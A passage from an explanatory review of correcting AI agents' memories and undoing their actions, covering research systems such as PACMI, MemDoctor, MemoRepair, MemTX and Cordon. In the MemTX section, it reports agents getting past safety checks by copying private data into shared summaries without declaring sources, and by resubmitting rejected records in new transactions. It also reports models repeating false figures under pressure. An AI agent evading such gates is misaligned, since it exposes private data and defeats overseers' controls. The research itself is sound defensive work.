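| The model reads the records | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| A program written by the model | 45.0% | 70.4% |
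| Exact recomputation | 64.7% | 91.6% |

Detection added 0.2 points with the worst repair method and 26.9 with the best. After a deletion, detection was useful on its own, raising the score from 9.0 to 58.2 percent even when the model did the repairs. In those cases the correct answer is usually that there is no record, which takes no calculation. For simple facts, the programs handled deletions worse than the model did, mostly because they returned values for records that no longer existed.

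Qwen failed at the calculation itself, getting only 7.1 percent of the changed definition items right even when Xu and colleagues gave it every relevant record after a source revision. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, got 91.8 percent right with every record and 50.0 percent with only a selection of them. A strong model can therefore make the repair without a program, but Sonnet had to read up to 44,357 tokens to derive one item.

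### Records that join the list later

To detect changes, a memory system has to track which records each item depends on. An obvious method is to watch the records that the model cited when it wrote the item. Xu and colleagues found that this method missed 16.9 percent of changed items after a source revision and 32.4 percent after a redefinition. It caught every change that the redefinition itself caused, but missed many that came afterwards.

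Suppose the stored item is "important contacts: Ana, Ben and Chloé", and it cites the records of their meetings. When Dan has his fourth meeting, he belongs on the list too, but none of the cited records has changed. Ana can also drop off the list just because an old meeting is now outside the time window. The item depended on Dan not having had a fourth meeting, and a citation doesn't record an absence. Conclusions in Doyle's truth maintenance system could similarly depend on something not being believed.

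Watching whole sources, such as the entire calendar, missed at most 0.6 percent of the changes. But calendars and inboxes change all the time, so this method also re-derived more than 99 percent of the unchanged items. This amounts to re-deriving everything at regular intervals, which is practical for 48 items but could require a lot of computation for an agent with thousands.

After a switch to another model, at least 97 percent of the correct answers stayed correct in each main test, and most of the failures were on definition items. Exported memories worked as well as the original if the export included the list of things to watch. Without that list, the new product detected none of the later changes. People who move their memories by pasting text from one assistant into another would probably lose the list.

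The invented records are tidier than real ones. Each definition is a single exact rule, whereas a real person may never have decided how many meetings make someone important. A program can't decide that for them, so the agent would have to ask.

### What depends on a sold-out hotel

Once a memory finds that one note is wrong, it still has to deal with the notes that depend on it. Wang and colleagues address this in PACMI, their October 2026 system, which stores memories as a graph. In their example, an agent is planning a hotel stay when it learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10. With the wording of the notes filled in for illustration, part of the graph could look like this:

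```
"Hotel X has rooms on January 10"  --supports-->  "Hotel X suits the trip"
"Hotel X suits the trip"           --used by-->   "Plan: stay at Hotel X"
"Hotel Y has rooms on January 10"
```

Every note has one of four states. When someone asks about the present, the state raises or lowers the note's place in the search results:

| State | Change to the search score | Note in this state after the news |
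|---|---|---|
| Active | +0.12 | Hotel Y has rooms |
| Needs verification | +0.04 | Hotel X suits the trip |
| Historical only | −0.10 | Plan: stay at Hotel X |
| Superseded | −0.22 | Hotel X has rooms |

The states spread by a fixed rule:

1. A model compares the news with the stored notes and finds the one that it directly replaces. That note becomes superseded.
2. The system follows the arrows from there. A note at the end of a "supports" arrow needs verification, and one at the end of a "used by" arrow becomes historical only.
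3. If several routes lead to the same note, it gets whichever state is lowest in the table.
4. Notes that no route reaches stay active.

The note about Hotel Y reads almost the same as the one about Hotel X, so a system that demoted similar notes would probably demote it. PACMI leaves it alone because no arrow leads to it. PACMI also keeps the old text, so the agent can still answer if the traveller asks where she had planned to stay. It got all such questions about the past right, while a rival method that rewrote memories in place got 42 percent right.

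The rule is cruder than Doyle's in one respect, because it doesn't account for whether a note has other support. If two independent notes supported the same claim and one failed, the claim would still need verification. This is usually a minor problem, since the agent only has to check something that turns out to be fine. The effect on a plan would be worse, because the plan would become historical only even if there were another good reason for it.

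On 300 test questions, PACMI answered 99 percent correctly, compared with 90 percent for the strongest alternative. However, it relied on arrows that Wang and colleagues had supplied by hand, and following them brought only a small gain. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question made much more difference. Without it, errors on the 100 questions containing one rose from 3 to 50.

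Each test case had only six older notes, and the model nearly always saw the news along with most of them, so it could usually work out for itself that the hotel plan had failed. In a memory with thousands of notes, a search might return the plan without the news, and the arrows could matter more, though nobody has shown this yet.

### Distorted notes that pass as evidence

An agent can also write a note incorrectly, and then no later event reveals the error. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao et al., 2026) describes an agent that stores a picture of a wallflower with the label "frangipani". When the user asks which photos show frangipani, the agent finds the note, cites it and returns the wrong picture. The answer looks well supported because it agrees with the memory.

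To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in an agent's notes and compared the results with edits that only reordered the sentences. In 133 cases, called *distortions*, they gave a note a plausible wrong value. The agent then answered 45 percent of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2 percent after the reordering. In 97 percent of the wrong answers, it quoted the distorted note as evidence. When they left the fact out of the note instead, the agent answered 28 percent wrongly.

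Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other note or picture held the right value, but by 10 when one did. An agent that merges its notes to save space may therefore delete the correct copy it would need to notice a mistake.

MemDoctor has the model check its own work, starting from the answer and going back through retrieval, updating and writing. Without being told that the answer was wrong, the model missed two thirds of the distortions. Even when told, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the note seemed to support the answer. The debt collectors who compared a dispute with their own files had the same problem, because checking a wrong record against itself doesn't reveal the error.

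The self-check still raised a small model's accuracy slightly on one benchmark, from 72.7 to 75.6 percent. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but broke 44 of 1,244 right ones. MemDoctor repairs a note that was wrong from the start by rewriting it from the original conversation, so the agent must have kept that conversation.

Some agents rewrite a single running summary after every action, so an error can be carried from one version to the next many times. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed the claims in one such agent's summary through a task and found that false ones persisted even after the agent had observed evidence against them. They examined only one run this way, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

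### Why the source matters more than the summary

*Reclaim Evaluation* tests what an agent needs to keep so that someone can correct it later. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A false remark that the pens cost $27 together leads the model to answer $55. A new session then gets only a short note from the first, and the user points out that the subtotal for the pens is wrong.

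A model can recalculate a total after a correction if it has a note listing the items and prices, but not if the note contains only "the total is $55". With notes of equal length, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and Grok 4.3, a much larger one, recovered the right total in 99 to 100 percent of trials when the note kept the items, and never when it kept only the conclusion. Padding the conclusion with extra text didn't help.

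A note that kept only a conclusion could be worse than no memory. Llama and Grok declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong figure in 17 percent of trials and Grok in 57 percent. Four of the eight models tested behaved this way, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases.

The models were much less cautious when the answer had to go into a form with a required number field. GPT-5.4 then repeated the wrong total from the note in 72 percent of trials, Claude Opus in 85 percent and Claude Sonnet in all of them. No model produced that number when given the same form with an empty note. A field that also accepts "insufficient information" would let a cautious model decline to give a number.

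Keeping the source in a note works best when the source is short. If a list of items is too long to fit, the model may add up only the items that remain and confidently give a wrong total, unless the note says the list is incomplete. Whoever writes the note also has to recognise what the source is. When a weak model wrote the notes and was told in one sentence to keep the source, later corrections succeeded in 49 to 88 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent when a leading model wrote them. The trials mostly used small sums and logic puzzles, where the right answer follows from a few facts. The source of a note such as "she tends to leave things out" could be a whole year of letters, which may be too long to keep.

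Agents that learn from past tasks store lessons such as "the task ends once the object is next to the lamp", and a wrong lesson can make an agent fail at something it could do before. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, linked each lesson to a full record of the attempt behind it and told the agent to consult that record when a lesson was unclear, conflicted with another or came from a failed attempt. With the lessons alone, agents failed 6.5 percent of the tasks they could usually do without memory, and with the links they failed 4.5 percent. Agents without any memory failed 9.7 percent of the same tasks when they tried again, so some of these failures are chance. But the links also raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2.

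### When the correction is false

A correction can itself be mistaken, and someone may plant one on purpose. An agent that accepts every correction is easy to mislead, while one that resists them all would keep the false debt on Ms Keller's file. *Reclaim Evaluation* tried several kinds of false correction on models whose notes contained the source:

| False correction | Model | Outcome with the source in the note |
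|---|---|---|
| Calls a correct figure wrong | Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 | Right answer in all trials |
| States a wrong total as established fact | Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus | Wrong total rejected in all trials |
| Repeats the false claim over four turns, or supplies a made-up source | Leading models | Resisted in 90 to 100% of trials |
| The same two attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | Resisted in 0 to 27% of trials |

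Having the source protects even a small model against a simple mistake, because the model can redo the sum and confirm that the figure was right. Persistent pressure and forged sources are harder to resist, and stronger models do much better against them. A company that saves money by using a small model for routine memory work would therefore be more exposed to deliberate tampering.

Without the source, a model can't reliably tell a true correction from a false one. When the user gave the right total as an instruction, Claude Sonnet adopted it every time, while Claude Opus adopted it in 22 percent of trials and otherwise declined to answer. When the user stated a wrong total as established fact, Sonnet adopted it in 9 percent of trials and Opus in 3 percent. The notes contained nothing that could confirm either total, so Sonnet was probably reacting to the user's phrasing.

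Automatic checks on dates and quotations stop only some bad corrections. The system from Sun and He accepts a change only if the evidence for it is in the memory and is newer than what it replaces. In tests, it rejected all 900 proposed changes with invented quotations, reversed dates or missing reasoning. However, it accepted all 290 proposals in which the newer statement was genuine but did not replace the older one. "My sister has moved to Austin" is newer than "I live in Seattle", but it doesn't change where the user lives.

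Preferring newer evidence can also help an attacker. Suppose the register withdraws Ms Keller's debt on Monday, and on Tuesday someone emails the benefits office claiming that the debt is hers after all. An agent that always accepts the latest evidence would record the debt again. It should check the claim against the register, and keep the withdrawal notice in its memory in case the email is false.

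## Withdrawing derived records and undoing an agent's actions

An agent that accepts a genuine correction still needs time to repair its memory, and it may have to act before it has finished. Suppose the benefits office's agent receives word at nine o'clock that Ms Keller has no court debt, and needs until eleven to rewrite everything it derived from the false entry. At ten, a caseworker asks it to draft a letter to her landlord. The agent can either rely on the suspect notes or work without them.

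### Withdrawal before repair

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, have the agent work without them. Their system, published in May 2026, handles a correction in five steps:

1. It follows the recorded links from the faulty source to everything that the agent produced from it. Links that only mark two records as similar don't count.
2. It takes all of these records out of use at once.
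3. It decides how to replace each one. It can repeat a calculation, have a model rewrite a summary from sources that are still valid, or retrain a skill stored in model weights. If none of these is possible, it removes the record.
4. It selects the replacements that are worth their cost and builds them.
5. It checks each replacement, and puts it into use only if it passes and everything it needs has passed too.

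At ten o'clock, the agent has no summary of Ms Keller's file, which is better than a summary with a false debt. But whoever deploys the agent has to decide what it should do when a record has been withdrawn. If the office pays unless it has a reason not to, Ms Keller's payment can restart at once. If it holds payments whenever a file is incomplete, withdrawing the summary prolongs the harm to her.

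### Choosing what to repair

Each repair takes computing time, so the system gives every withdrawn record a value *w* and a repair cost *c*. It then looks for the set of records with the highest total of

*w* − *λ* × *c*,

where *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. A record can be in the set only if every withdrawn record that it needs is there too.

Suppose the agent had written a summary of Ms Keller's file and a procedure for her yearly review that reads the summary. With *λ* = 1 and invented values, the options are:

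| Repair | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary only | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Procedure only | 6 | 2 | Not allowed, since it needs the summary |
| Both | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The system repairs both the summary and the procedure. If it judged each record separately, it would reject the summary and so lose the procedure. Repairing both gains 8 − 6*λ*, so the system would leave both withdrawn if *λ* were above 4/3. With the value of 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests, even the summary would be worth repairing on its own.

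Listing every option becomes impractical with dozens of records. Zhao and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a *minimum cut*, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. For the example, the network is:

```
start      --4-->          procedure
procedure  --unlimited-->  summary
summary    --2-->          end
```

Keeping the procedure gains 4 by itself, and keeping the summary loses 2. The system can separate the start from the end by cutting the first link, which gives up the procedure's gain of 4, or the last link, which accepts the summary's loss of 2. It cuts the last link because that is the smaller loss, so it keeps both records and gains 4 − 2 = 2. In one test, the exact method restored 45.1 percent of the repairable records after a correction, while a simpler rule that favoured records with a high ratio of value to cost restored 41.2 percent.

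### How much stays in use, and how much comes back

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on recorded tool use and on long tasks that depend on memory. They deleted or corrected sources, or changed the interface of a tool the agent relied on. Six existing memory systems, none of which withdraws whole cascades of derived records, left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected records in use. Between 92.4 and 99.7 percent of the later actions still relied on invalid information.

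MemoRepair scored 0 percent on both measures because of its design. It withdraws every record it can reach, so no affected record can stay in use if the system has every link. Deleting all the affected records would also score 0 percent. The result depends on complete provenance. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1 percent of the links, 17.7 percent of the affected records stayed in use, and when they dropped 5 percent, 61.8 percent did. The share is this high because one missing link can hide every record further down the chain. Real agents may well lack more than 1 percent of their links, since Xu and colleagues found that even the list of records a model cites is incomplete.

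MemoRepair did not restore most of the withdrawn records. The table shows the share it restored, excluding records it had marked for removal from the start.

| Test | After a deletion | After a correction | After a tool change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 22.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Long tasks | 5.1% | 33.1% | 17.0% |

Skipping repairs to reduce cost explains little of this loss. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 5.5 to 48.8 percent, and MemoRepair restored more than nine tenths of that amount at 57 to 76 percent of the cost. Deletions were the hardest to recover from because many derived records need the deleted source as an input, whereas a correction supplies a replacement source.

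Replacements need checking because a model can notice a change and still derive the wrong new value, as mostly happened in the MemShift tests. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format of replacements, the false-pass rate was 88.6 percent. It was 29.8 percent when they checked only performance on earlier tasks, and zero with the full set of checks. They caution that a replacement can pass every check and still prove wrong later.

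Withdrawing records also leaves model weights unchanged. For a skill that an agent had learned through training, withdrawal stopped the use of outdated records but barely reduced what the weights retained. Unlearning reduced what the weights retained, but 83.4 percent of actions still used outdated records, so the agent needed both methods.

These experiments do not show how much harm withdrawal prevents. The published task score counts missing and outdated records instead of measuring whether the agent completed its tasks. It also penalizes an outdated record left in use one and a half times as heavily as a withdrawn one, so withdrawing everything is bound to score better than doing nothing.

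### Checks before an agent relies on a record

Withdrawal starts only after someone has found the error, by which time the agent may have acted on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, therefore separate writing something down from relying on it. In their system, published in July 2026, every new record is tentative until it passes four checks:

- *Evidence.* The agent that wrote it gave a confidence of at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
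- *Time.* The record applies now.
- *Conflict.* No better record disagrees. If someone committed a rival value after the current task began, the system rejects the new record as late. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between two sources goes to the user.
- *Dependencies.* Nothing that the record derives from is awaiting withdrawal.

A *gate* then blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds and outgoing emails, while relevant tentative records are still pending, including the agent's own. For tasks declared high-risk, the gate also requires at least one record that the system has cleared as safe to act on.

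The running example from Li and colleagues is a customer support agent handling order 841. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A lookup tool reports that the order qualifies for a refund | The system stores this as tentative |
| The agent tries to pay the refund | The gate blocks the payment and gives the reason |
| The record passes the four checks | The system commits it, and the agent pays |
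| The agent summarises the case in the customer's profile | The system links the summary to the record |
| Someone finds that the lookup was wrong | The system revokes the record, sets the summary aside for rebuilding, and logs the refund as "leaked" |

The last row shows how repair differs by type. The system removes a false belief, but it rebuilds a summary from the remaining sources because the summary may contain other facts worth keeping. For an action, it logs a duty to compensate, or a leak if the action is irreversible.

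The wrong refund went out even though the record had passed every check. The checks test whether a source is trusted and whether other records disagree, but not whether the record is true. A court register would probably have a high authority score, so the record of Ms Keller's false debt could pass too. The extra condition for high-risk tasks is also weak, because any cleared record satisfies it. A verified delivery address could allow an unrelated refund.

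### How MemTX performed

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases, of which 60 were traps and 30 were ordinary tasks, so a system that blocked everything would fail. They added 56 harder cases that combine several faults, and 24 refund episodes. All the tools were simulated. They ran MemTX and eight alternatives on five models.

MemTX got 81 to 96 percent of cases right on four of the models in the main test, more than any alternative. On GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX scored 75.6 percent and the best alternative scored 77.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. MemTX solved 88 to 93 percent of the harder cases on four models but only 52 percent on the fifth.

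In the refund episodes, MemTX never took an irreversible action on a wrong value, while the alternatives did so in 12.5 to 50 percent of episodes. With GPT-5.5 it also completed every episode, so it didn't avoid these errors by refusing to act. However, Li and colleagues designed the cases around the faults that MemTX is meant to prevent, and they rebuilt the alternatives themselves. The advantage might be smaller in independent tests on real software.

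Agents got past the checks in two ways. Some copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. The system then had no link to inspect, and every method failed in all of these cases with every model. In other cases, the system correctly rejected an outdated record as late, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. The rival value was already in the store when the new transaction began, so the outdated record no longer counted as late.

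Li and colleagues state three further limits of their system. It never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. It logs compensation as an obligation but does not carry it out, so a customer who is owed money still depends on someone to pay. It also permanently labels each tool as reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be easy to stop until the bank settles it.

### Erasing, compensating and neither

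Undoing what an agent has done outside its memory is harder. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a developer can always cut an agent's working context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse its changes to the world. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 had any rollback mechanism. Some of these mechanisms only restore a stored fact or undo an unfinished workflow, and mechanisms for undoing outside effects were the rarest.

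*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions in ordinary software by what an undo can achieve. Applied to the benefits office:

| Action | Example | What the office can do | What the landlord learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasable | The agent drafts a letter about Ms Keller's debt | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Compensable | It tells the landlord that the rent will be late | Send a cancellation | Two messages that contradict each other |
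| Irreversible | It tells the landlord that she is suspected of fraud | Explain the mistake | The accusation, and the explanation if someone sends one |

Payments are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes money transfers as irreversible, along with regulatory filings such as reports of suspicious activity. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that banks can void fraudulent transactions and that American law lets people dispute fraudulent card charges. Whether a payment is reversible therefore depends partly on whether an institution has the power to reverse it and agrees to.

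In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to put it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. In their draft labels, they marked 115 of 536 tools for AI agents as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft labels in only 75 of 148 cases. Most of his other ratings were stricter, so the true number of irreversible tools may be higher.

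You can't always tell from a tool's name what an undo will achieve. In browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

An undo can also destroy somebody else's work. If a colleague had edited a file after an agent changed it, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit every time. This is the same mistake as restoring Ms Keller's old bank balance and losing her friend's €50. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

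### Preparing the undo in advance

Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore requires every tool to have three parts. In a tool that deletes a database, for example, the first part saves the database's structure and contents, the second deletes it, and the third can rebuild it from the saved copy. External mail and payments cannot be undone, so the system delays them until agents earlier in the queue have finalised their work. *Parallax* (2026) also saves the state of its own files before a destructive action, and it recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside its control.

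Other systems adapt the saga, in which each step has a compensating action. As *POLAR* (2026) describes them, SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it plans a job, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. Undoing actions becomes difficult when several agents work on the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, and describes rollback as the area where existing systems fall furthest short of its design.

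Delaying the outside effect is safer. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's changes to files in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task passes a check. If the office's agent updates Ms Keller's file and writes to her landlord, a failed check discards both the update and the letter, so the landlord never hears of the debt. However, the check covers things like permissions and leaks of sensitive data, so a letter about a false debt would probably pass unless someone found the error while the letter was waiting.

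Discarding the private copy took a median of 4 milliseconds in 15 trials, and the agent could continue working each time. Restoring the files with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, mainly because Git does not manage every file an agent creates. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it so that a later action can compensate for it.

### What someone outside is told

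Most of these notices are for the people who run the agent. Waghmare and Sufi's default for restorable actions is "Act, then notify". By their definition, nobody outside has seen such an action, so the notice is presumably for the agent's operator. In *Task-State Governance*, the undo screen shows the user which effects the system can't compensate for automatically. When a refund leaks, MemTX adds an entry to its log, but its procedure has no step for telling the customer.

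The cancellation message is the closest these systems come to notifying an outsider. Like any correction, it would work better if it also gave the landlord the true explanation. Cordon's outbox could help the office find everyone who needs such a message, because it records where each message went.

### What waiting costs

Withdrawing records before repair roughly doubles the repair time. Suppose that a repair takes 100 minutes with withdrawal and 52 without, in line with the ratio Zhao and colleagues measured, and that the agent needs an affected record once a minute. The agent then acts on outdated information 52 times without withdrawal, or finds the record missing 100 times with it. If it waits whenever a record is missing, withdrawal is worthwhile when a wrong action does more than 100/52, or about 1.9, times as much harm as a delay. A false accusation to a landlord easily exceeds that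 threshold, while an outdated restaurant tip may not. The calculation leaves out the lasting harm from records that are never restored.

How much a gate reduces an agent's performance depends on how many records have been cleared and which tasks the gate covers. Once a memory held plenty of cleared records, the strictest version of MemTX's gate made almost no difference to the score on most models. With a new memory, the agent completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases, because it couldn't use records that nobody had cleared yet. When the gate applied only to tasks that call for an irreversible action, the agent completed at most 4 fewer of the 90 main cases. Operators of a new deployment should therefore expect more blocked work at first, and have good reason to reserve the strictest gate for those tasks.

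Human approval also adds delay. In Cordon's tests on risky tasks, approvals raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, but in an office the right person may not answer for hours. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 harmless recorded runs and counted 1,904 requests for permission. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who get that many requests may start approving them without looking, which would remove much of the protection.

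*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that being able to undo an agent's actions may lead users to monitor it less if someone else bears the cost of reversing mistakes. It also notes that a rollback cannot undo a physical injury caused by a robot.

Which actions need a gate also depends on whose losses count. An office might gate only outgoing payments and classify "hold payment" as reversible, because a clerk can release the money later. This would protect the office from paying by mistake, but its agent could still stop Ms Keller's housing benefit based on a tentative note. If a clerk released the money two months later, the office's accounts would be correct again, but she may already have lost her flat.
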